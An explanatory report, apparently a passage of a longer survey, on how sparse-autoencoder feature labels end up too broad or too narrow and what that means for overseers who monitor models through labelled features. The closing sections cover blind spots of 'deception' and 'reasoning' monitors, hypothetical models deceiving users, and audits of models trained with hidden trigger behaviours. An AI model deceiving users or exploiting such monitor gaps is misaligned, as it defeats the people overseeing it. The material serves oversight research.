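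Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired in its place. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the first-letter component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

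The obvious labels for these two features are "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'". "Words starting with S" is too broad, because the feature does not activate on a word that clearly fits. "The word 'short'" describes the other feature's inputs well but not its full effect, since the feature also supplies the word's first letter. Someone looking for every place where the model represents an initial S would have to check both features, but the labels don't show this.

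To measure how common the problem is, Chanin and colleagues collected words on which all the main features for a letter were silent even though the probe identified the letter correctly. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction also had some similarity to the probe:

Absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the probe gets right

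The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the main feature fires weakly instead of not at all. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. Even so, absorption appeared in every language model SAE tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those that use fewer features per token.

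Whether a label is too broad or too narrow can also depend on how sparse the dictionary is. Chanin and colleagues report precision and recall for the feature as a detector of the letter, so their precision corresponds to the label's recall, and vice versa. In very sparse dictionaries, the label "words starting with S" tends to have high recall and low precision, so it is too broad. In dictionaries with many active features per token, the feature also fires on words that start with other letters, so the label is too narrow.

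First letters may be an extreme case. Every word has one, so any feature for a single word could be an absorber. The experiment with artificial activations suggests that other general features will have gaps too, but we can't tell from the rates for letters how many gaps to expect in a feature for dogs or legal language.

### Why a different dictionary size doesn't help

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size produces features at a natural level. If so, there is no such level for labels to match. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. But the larger dictionary's features weren't basic units either. When the team trained another SAE on the decoder directions, many features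 decomposed into more general components.

Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work with the same method, in which a feature for Einstein decomposed into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A larger dictionary can therefore replace several general features with one specific feature that combines them. "Einstein" may be an exact label for that feature, but someone searching the labels for "physicist" would miss it.

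Forcing the dictionary to use fewer features per input doesn't reliably help. Zhang and Wang found that activity tends to be more concentrated in a few features when sparsity is greater. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They leave open whether sparsity divides concepts more finely or mainly suppresses the weaker features. They also report that the features with the largest share of activation are harder to interpret and more often duplicates, so an average label score that counts every feature equally can hide poor labels on the features that matter most.

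A label therefore has the right breadth only for a particular dictionary. A team that retrains its SAE at another size needs to label the features again, even if some look familiar.

### Dictionaries with general and specific levels

Another approach trains the SAE to learn general and specific features together. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025. Training requires a small first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the feature for "starts with S" is in the first part and the feature for "short" comes later. If the general feature didn't activate on "short", the first reconstruction would be missing the information about the starting letter, and the specific feature couldn't supply it because that reconstruction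 uses only the first part.

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific feature belongs to which general one. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) added these links. Each specific feature, or child, has a parent at a more general level, and the SAE sets the child's activation to zero whenever the parent is silent:

f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at each level, where x̂_t is the contribution of level t alone:

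Loss = Σ_l ‖x̂_1 + … + x̂_l − x‖²

A "short" feature under "starts with S" could fire only when its parent did, so it couldn't replace it. During training, the software also moves children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents where reconstruction needs more improvement.

Cao and colleagues show that a simpler method, searching an ordinary dictionary for features that fire only when some other feature does, isn't enough to identify parents and children. One of their features fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Two features that fire only alongside it respond to more specific uses of time words. A third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and it passes the test because the time feature also has a weak, apparently meaningless activation on those words.

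They therefore added a second condition. A probe estimates the direction of the child's concept, c, and the pair is scored by how well both decoder directions match it:

Score = min(c · d_child, c · d_parent)

The political feature scored much lower than the other two. Taking the smaller of the two values prevents a parent unrelated to the concept from passing just because its child scores well.

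Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 features. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than a standard SAE, and the tree SAE produced substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. But many of the tree SAE's features never fired, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition.

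None of these results measures how broad a label is. Cao and colleagues found that labels for the two designs scored about equally well, but they used the standard automated method, which often fails to detect that a label is too broad. With a tree, a general label such as "time words" would probably have fewer hidden exceptions. A tree also shows which features each label has to be distinguished from. An explainer could read passages for a feature's siblings alongside the feature's own, which would give it a reason, which the students in the 1976 naming experiment lacked, to use a more specific name.

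### How many features share a label

McCann counted exact repetitions to measure how often labels fail to separate features. The 722 expert-labelled features, from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, had only 235 distinct labels. Each label applied to 3.07 features on average, though the median was 1. 593 of the features (82%) shared a label with at least one other, and the ten most common labels covered 39% of the collection.

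McCann summarises this with a quantity called descriptive resolution, which is the information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to. With N features, and n_a of them sharing label a:

Resolution = log₂ N − Σ_a (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

The first term is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of N equally likely features. The sum is the average number still needed after reading the label. Suppose that four of eight features are labeled "plural nouns", two are labeled "verbs", and the other two each have a label of their own. Without labels, singling out a feature takes three questions. After reading the label, it takes two questions for each plural-noun feature, one for each verb feature and none for the other two, an average of 1.25. The resolution is therefore 1.75 bits out of a possible 3.

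For the 722 features, the maximum is 9.50 bits and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features. If the 235 labels had been used equally often, they would still have provided only 7.88 bits, because k labels can provide at most log₂ k bits.

The experts wrote separate notes on 70 features, and some of them supply context that the label lacks, such as algebra. Thirty-nine of the notes contain words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", so the experts often knew that a label was incomplete.

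### What these features were collected for

The features come from a project largely about grammar. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how the two models choose between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence structures, they compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, estimated how much each feature changed the model's preference between the two verb forms, and kept the features with the largest effects.

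They also studied classifiers that distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Most of the features behind the classifiers' decisions concerned gender rather than profession.

Features selected in this way are bound to have similar labels. All 722 seem to have come from these experiments, though this is an inference based on how closely the labels fit. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 are about singular or plural words, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", and the other two are "she" and "he".

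The 13 labels cover 307 features, or 43% of the collection. By the formula above, they account for about 2.14 of the 2.85 missing bits, so three quarters of the measured ambiguity concerns grammatical number. McCann acknowledges part of this, saying that the Gemma labels resolve less than the Pythia labels (62% of the maximum against 81%) largely because more of the Gemma features come from one conceptual region. The figure of 82% is therefore a poor estimate for a random sample of features. There is also a small discrepancy in the feature count, since McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722.

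The purpose of the labels also matters. The project's public code, posted under the name saprmarks, uses them mainly in circuit diagrams, where a short shared name is convenient. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. In a separate exercise, they asked members of an AI safety training community to describe features. The participants often wrote topics, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Researchers studying verb agreement focused more on grammatical number and may have focused less on topic.

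McCann's count may also understate how many features share a label. It matches only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels even though a reader could hardly choose between them. And the 722 features are a tiny part of the dictionaries they came from. Labelling the rest could only increase the number called "plural nouns", though it might lower the overall share of features with a repeated label.

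McCann didn't measure machine-written labels but expects them to be at least as repetitive, since explainers see fewer examples and researchers select labels by scores that don't penalise repetition. Machine labels are often longer than this collection's three-word average, and their wording varies more, so exact repetition might be rarer even if the labels separate features no better. For example, "nouns in plural form" and "plural nouns in various contexts" would count as two labels. A study of machine labels would need to compare meanings, or test whether a scorer can use each label to pick out the right feature.

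### What a detection score can and can't reveal

McCann also offers a proof that detection scores can't reveal shared labels. A feature's score depends only on its label, the test texts and the record of where the feature fires. If two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, all three are identical, so their scores must be identical too, however many other features have the same label.

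The proof is valid, but it assumes identical activations, and in that case a shared label may be correct. Suppose a label covers the set of inputs L, and two features fire on the sets F and G. The label is exact for both features only if L = F and L = G, so F must equal G. If two features with the same label fire on different inputs, the label must be too broad, too narrow or both for at least one of them. McCann describes shared labels as independent of the errors found by earlier research, but when the features have different activations, shared labels result from the wrong breadth.

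A good score can detect that error. Suppose a collection has 100,000 tokens, of which 4,000 are plural nouns. One feature fires on all 4,000 and another only on the 100 that occur in algebra, and both are labeled "plural nouns". For the algebra feature, the label's balanced accuracy is 0.98, but its F1 is 0.05. McCann's warning therefore applies in practice to scores like balanced accuracy with random negatives, but not to every score based on predicting activations.

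F1 would not help separate features that fire on the same inputs but have different effects. In some of their notes on "plural nouns" features, the experts mention that the features predict specific words, such as "are" or "were". Only a label that includes what each feature predicts could separate these features.

McCann's easier remedy is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features with the same label. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which is the label of 101 features, would become 0.009. This needs no new judgements, but it penalises every repeated label. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. A model may carry the same information through several layers, so some of these features probably represent the same thing and deserve the same label.

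Dividing by the number of features with the same label would penalise features in different layers as heavily as ten features called "she" in a single dictionary, which are either duplicates or have labels that miss some detail. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by rewording the label for each feature. Counting repetitions separately for each dictionary would solve the problem with layers but not the one with rewording.

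### The discrimination score

The more thorough remedy tests whether a label can separate a feature from its neighbours. The discrimination score takes four steps:

1. Record where every feature fires in a reference collection of texts.
2. Choose the k features whose activations overlap most with those of the target feature, measured by intersection over union.
3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates the target but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the target.
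4. Give a judge the target's label and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that the target fires.

The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates the target:

Discrimination = (1/k) Σ_g P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

Here g runs over the neighbours, J is the judge's estimate, t⁺ is the text that activates the target, and t⁻ is the text that activates the neighbour. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, but only if ties count as half. The published formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that answered "yes" to both texts every time would produce a score of 0.

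McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score. The estimate seems to count a detection score as a single comparison. The 32 pairs require 64 judgements, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature in their detection tests. At the prices EleutherAI quoted in July 2024, 64 judgements for each of a million features would cost about $1,600 with GPT-4o mini. McCann proposed the score without testing it on any labels, so its practical problems are largely unknown, though some follow from the definition.

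If the algebra feature fires only where its parent, the general plural feature, also fires, no text activates the algebra feature alone, so evaluators can't form the pair of texts required for the score. The score therefore leaves out the comparison that would show that "plural nouns" is too broad a label for the algebra feature. In a tree SAE, this would rule out every comparison between a child and its parent. Evaluators could instead compare texts that activate both features with texts that activate only the parent.

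The opposite problem is that step 2 would miss related features that never fire together. The features for lowercase and capital L respond to different tokens, as do those for "starts with S" and "short", so each pair has zero overlap. Measuring overlap over whole passages would recover some of these pairs, but mostly because frequent features often occur in the same passage. EleutherAI's search by decoder direction could also find some of them. In the experiment with artificial activations, the absorbing unit's direction was a mixture that included feature 0, so the two units would look similar even though they never fired together. McCann expects different ways of choosing neighbours to rank labels similarly, but hasn't tested this.

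Narrow labels also tend to get higher scores than broad ones, as they do with balanced accuracy on close negatives. Suppose the "don't stop" feature has a neighbour that fires on "stop" after "never". The label "stop" fits every text in the test, so it ties on every pair and scores 0.5. A label that fits only a tenth of the target's texts, and none of the neighbour's, wins a tenth of the pairs and ties on the rest, so it scores 0.55.

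## Reading feature labels when overseeing a model

Someone who monitors a model through its features usually sees labels and activations, but not the passages behind the labels. If a feature labelled "deception" never fires during a transcript, they may conclude that the model deceived nobody. A label that is too broad mainly undermines this kind of conclusion, because the feature may respond to only some forms of deception. If a feature labelled "bribery" fires, they may conclude that the text is about bribes. A label that is too narrow mainly undermines conclusions like this one, because the feature may also fire on text about other things.

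### Conclusions from firing and from silence

Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of transcripts, and a feature labelled "deception" fires on a tenth of those and on no others. The feature may respond only to invented sources, in which case its label is too broad. A transcript on which it fires is certain to be deceptive, but if it does not fire, the probability of deception drops only from 10% to 9.1%, because 9 of every 99 such transcripts are deceptive.

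Now suppose a feature labelled "bribery" fires on every text that discusses payments, which is 20% of texts. Bribery occurs in 1% of texts and always involves a payment. This label is too narrow. When the feature doesn't fire, bribery can be ruled out. When it does fire, the probability of bribery rises only from 1% to 5%.

| | "Deception" | "Bribery" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the label covers | 10% | 1% |
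| Texts on which the feature fires | 1% | 20% |
| Recall of the label | 1 | 0.05 |
| Precision of the label | 0.10 | 1 |
| Probability that the label applies if the feature fires | 100% | 5% |
| Probability that the label applies if the feature is silent | 9.1% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy with random silent texts | 0.955 | 0.525 |

Both probabilities follow from recall and precision. Let q be the share of texts that the label covers, r its recall and p its precision:

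Pr(label applies | feature fires) = r

Pr(label applies | feature is silent) = q(1 − p) / (1 − qp/r)

An overseer needs a label's recall to interpret the feature when it fires, and mainly the label's precision to interpret the feature when it doesn't. If the "deception" label had a precision of 0.5, the probability of deception would drop to 5.3% when the feature didn't fire. With a precision of 0.9, it would drop to 1.1%.

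The balanced accuracies are for a scorer that makes no mistakes. A team that kept only labels scoring above 0.8 would discard "bribery" and keep "deception", even though an inactive "deception" feature is almost no evidence that deception is absent.

Everyday use would also expose the narrow label sooner than the broad one. Over 10,000 texts, the "bribery" feature raises 2,000 alarms, and 1,900 of them concern ordinary payments. Anyone who reads a few dozen will notice the mistake. Over 10,000 transcripts, the "deception" feature raises 100 alarms and misses 900 deceptive transcripts. Because all 100 alarms are correct, the overseer would probably trust the feature more.

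To find the missed cases, the overseer has to read silent transcripts and recognise deception by some other means. At these rates, one silent transcript in eleven is deceptive. If deception occurred in only one transcript in a thousand, the overseer would have to read about 1,100 silent transcripts on average to find a missed case.

Recall also depends on which texts the overseer monitors. In a company's accounts department, 80% of messages might mention payments, while 1% still mention bribery. The "bribery" feature would then be right 1.25% of the time, so recall measured on general web text would be four times too high.

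### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

A label can be too broad and too narrow at the same time, as the 2026 study of "reasoning" features by Ma and colleagues illustrates. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning text. For each, they ranked the SAE features by how much more strongly each fired on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100.

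In the 14 main combinations, which cover two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the features' activations averaged 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations higher on reasoning text than on ordinary text. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread in both kinds of text, a feature with a difference in this range would be more active on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one only 68% to 77% of the time. These features were modest detectors of reasoning even before anyone looked for counterexamples.

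Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens or short phrases into ordinary text. A feature that detects reasoning should hardly react, since the text still contains no reasoning. They classified each feature by the largest rise in activation from any insertion method. The table shows their results averaged over the 14 main combinations.

| Rise in activation, in standard deviations | Average share of features | Range |
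|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Their headline finding, that 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, includes the small rises.

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on up to 20 of the features that didn't respond from each combination, 248 in all. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected. Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its highest level on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5% of that level.

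None of the 248 features passed, and the study classed 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. Many fired on planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or on formal openings such as "We are given". In one illustration, a feature activates on a complaint about a noisy coffee machine but not on the start of a proof about a rational number.

If a feature's label is both too narrow and too broad, an overseer could be wrong to infer from the feature firing that the model is reasoning, or from it not firing that the model isn't.

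It is less clear how often this would happen on ordinary transcripts. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, so it showed that exceptions exist but didn't measure how common they are. The standard was also strict, because Tian and colleagues found that some features with good labels fail to fire on texts that people can't distinguish from their usual triggers. A feature's failure to fire on a few paraphrases therefore doesn't prove that its label is useless. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread reasoning over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

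They also suggest why such labels might often be too broad. Suppose reasoning text adds a steady cue, such as a recurring "wait", with strength 1 in one direction. It also adds a component that varies with the wording and has a total strength of about 1 spread over 100 other directions, so each of those directions receives only about 0.1.

The SAE's penalty λ‖f‖₁ shrinks every feature activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 80% of its strength, while only about 1% of the squared length of the varied component survives. The remaining feature tracks the cue, but an explainer given examples of it firing on reasoning text may label it "reasoning". This calculation assumes the dictionary already contains all the right directions. It shows how the problem could arise, but real training may behave differently.

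### Good scores from untrained networks

A high label score can also lead an overseer to credit a model with concepts it never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

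In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance. Even a random network gives a token the same starting pattern each time it occurs, and the control removes that consistency.

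The labels may still have been accurate. A random network may well contain a feature that fires on every "stop" and nothing else, and the label "the word 'stop'" would then have perfect recall and precision. Heap and colleagues didn't measure breadth, so we can't estimate from their result how many labels were too broad or too narrow. The result does show that a dictionary of single-word features can get a good average score, though it would be of little use to someone looking for deception.

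Their other measurement bears more closely on breadth. For each feature, they computed how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

Entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way.

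A feature's entropy offers a quick check on its label. If the entropy is near zero but the label names a topic, the label is probably too broad. A label can pass this check and still be too broad, because entropy doesn't measure context. For example, the "don't stop" feature fires on a single token, but the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values or let them change only slightly during training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

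They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If the same is true of real models, a rare behaviour such as deception may have no feature of its own. A search for "deception" would then return whichever feature has the closest label.

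### A neuron for cats and cars

Some features look like mixtures because the observer has no category for what their triggers have in common. The standard example of a mixture is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts together.

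In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata had helped establish the earlier view and now works at Goodfire. The essay argues that most apparent mixtures have an ordinary explanation and that researchers can study neurons directly, without an SAE.

The cat-and-car neuron also fires on the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its activation below zero. Cammarata concludes that it detects a V shape.

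Earlier researchers had generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that these images picked up whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the network more like real photographs do. They also studied what lowers the neuron's activation, because a correct account should explain both what raises it and what lowers it.

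*What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, rejects a similar idea, that such a neuron represents "sleekness". A sleekness neuron should also fire on snakes and ferrets, but the article reports that researchers ran experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that they fired only on cats and cars. Flames and spray are neither cats nor cars, so if they reliably activate the InceptionV1 neuron, "cats and cars" can't be a complete label for it. Foxes are weaker evidence against the label because their faces resemble those of cats.

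The label "V shape" could itself be too broad. The two labels make different predictions about a curled-up cat, a car seen from the side and a flock of geese in formation. If the neuron fired only on the geese, "V shape" would be clearly better. If it fired on none of them, the correct label might be something like "tapering fronts". A list of matching images isn't enough to choose between the two labels, but we could do so by measuring their precision and recall on the same photographs.

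Cammarata claims that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

The new figures depend on what counts as a single job for a neuron. Cammarata notes this, and adds that neurons also tend to activate weakly on related things. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The label "the Titanic" therefore has low recall if every activation counts, and much higher recall if only strong ones do. Tigges and colleagues likewise note that whether a neuron counts as a mixture can depend on what one accepts as a single concept.

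Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to neurons growing by small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the combination understandable but doesn't supply a short label. Someone who knew only the first and last steps couldn't have predicted which other phrases the neuron would pick up. Overseers need a label that predicts new cases, and understanding a neuron's origin doesn't always provide one.

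The essay also connects a neuron's breadth to the size of its network. In a smaller version of an image model, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific kinds. In a test that 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The 10 neurons remained interpretable but became broader, and one of them combined what had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. A label written for one version of a network could therefore be too broad or too narrow for a neuron with a similar role in another.

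Other researchers were more cautious about what all this means. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, relays three replies:

- Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
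- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. These objections concern the state of the field, and the V shape could be right even if all three critics are right too. Cammarata accepts that the essay isn't a full solution and that it's unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

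The V-shape case suggests that people writing labels look for a property that X and Y share before settling on "X or Y", and then test it on inputs that are neither. If a feature fires on threats and on penalty clauses in contracts, the label "threats or contracts" would cover many contracts that have no penalties. "Consequences for not complying" might fit better. If that label is right, the feature should also fire on school rules and parking notices, which is easy to check.

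### Choosing features by label in an audit

Auditors can't inspect every feature, so they often use labels to choose which ones to examine. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons by their effects on the output as well as by their labels and the passages that activate them most strongly. A neuron can therefore still be picked when its label omits its effect, as with the neuron that promotes "John".

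They applied this to open models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as responding differently to a secret trigger. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to find the neurons behind the new behaviour, and used the results to build auditing methods. These neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours.

Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could check the auditor's conclusions without relying on any label score. They could also check their detectors of harmful text by comparing the neurons' performance with that of classifiers trained on labelled examples.

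These checks measure whether labels lead to useful neurons, which is an easier standard to meet than having the right breadth. An auditor who finds a neuron labelled "computer security" can read the passages that activate it, discover that it fires only on password theft, and continue the audit. The same label would be a problem in an automatic monitor that assumes nothing is wrong when the neuron does not fire, because the monitor could miss other security threats.

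Searching by label can also miss the features that matter. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 grade 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded the SAE features active just before each grade and kept those that fired disproportionately on summaries experts had rated well or badly. In the late layer they focused on, Gemma had 42 to 87 such features per criterion.

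Simple classifiers using these features often agreed with the experts better than the models' own grades did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement for Gemma rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for coherence and from −0.42 to 0.56 for fluency, but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 for consistency. The Neuronpedia labels for these Gemma features were about numbers and code, so an auditor searching the labels for "coherence" or "quality" would have found none of the features.

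The labels may be accurate, since some features may respond to digits or formatting that happen to be more common in poor summaries. Haldar and colleagues also warn that summaries of the same article, or from the same summarising system, can appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier might partly recognise the source. Alternatively, a label written from ordinary web text may describe what usually activates a feature but miss what the feature does when the model is about to give a grade. Overseers who choose features by how they behave on known cases, and read the labels afterwards, don't have to decide in advance which of these possibilities is true.

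### What to report with a label

A reader can't turn an activation into a probability using a single score. The table shows a fuller entry for the hypothetical "deception" feature.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | "Deception" (describes inputs, with no test of the effect on outputs) |
| Test texts | 10,000 chat transcripts, 10% of them deceptive |
| Cutoff for firing | Any activation above zero |
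| Balanced accuracy, random negatives | 0.955 |
| Balanced accuracy, close negatives | 0.50, using deceptive transcripts without activation |
| Recall | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.10 |
| Near misses | Fires on invented sources, but not on false claims to have finished a task |
| Other features with this label | Nine in the same dictionary |

Reporting the score with its negative examples shows what the test could detect. Here, 0.955 looks excellent on its own but not beside the 0.50. The report should list recall and precision separately because the overseer uses them to answer different questions, and an average would hide which conclusion is unsafe.

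The entry should also give the number of texts behind each figure. If the figure of 0.10 came from five of 50 deceptive transcripts activating the feature, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.21. Even if a feature behaves as its label predicts on all 20 near misses, the true failure rate on such texts could be as high as 14%. Because scores shift so much between draws of examples, it also helps to report results for several draws.

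The number of features that share a label affects what an overseer can conclude when none of them fires. Suppose ten features labelled "deception" each fire on a different tenth of the deceptive transcripts. If none fires on a transcript, that transcript is not deceptive. If all ten instead fire on the same tenth, the probability of deception when none fires is 9.1%, the same as with a single feature. The entry should therefore give both the number of features and how much they overlap.

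Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised network. For a whole dictionary, this baseline shows how much of the average score the same pipeline would get without any learned concepts. It can't replace the checks on individual labels, because even a random network can have features with perfect labels.

Near misses may be the most useful item because they allow a reader to correct the label. In the example, a reader might use them to replace "deception" with "invented sources". An overseer who read the new label would know that when the feature is inactive, this is no evidence against other kinds of deception.
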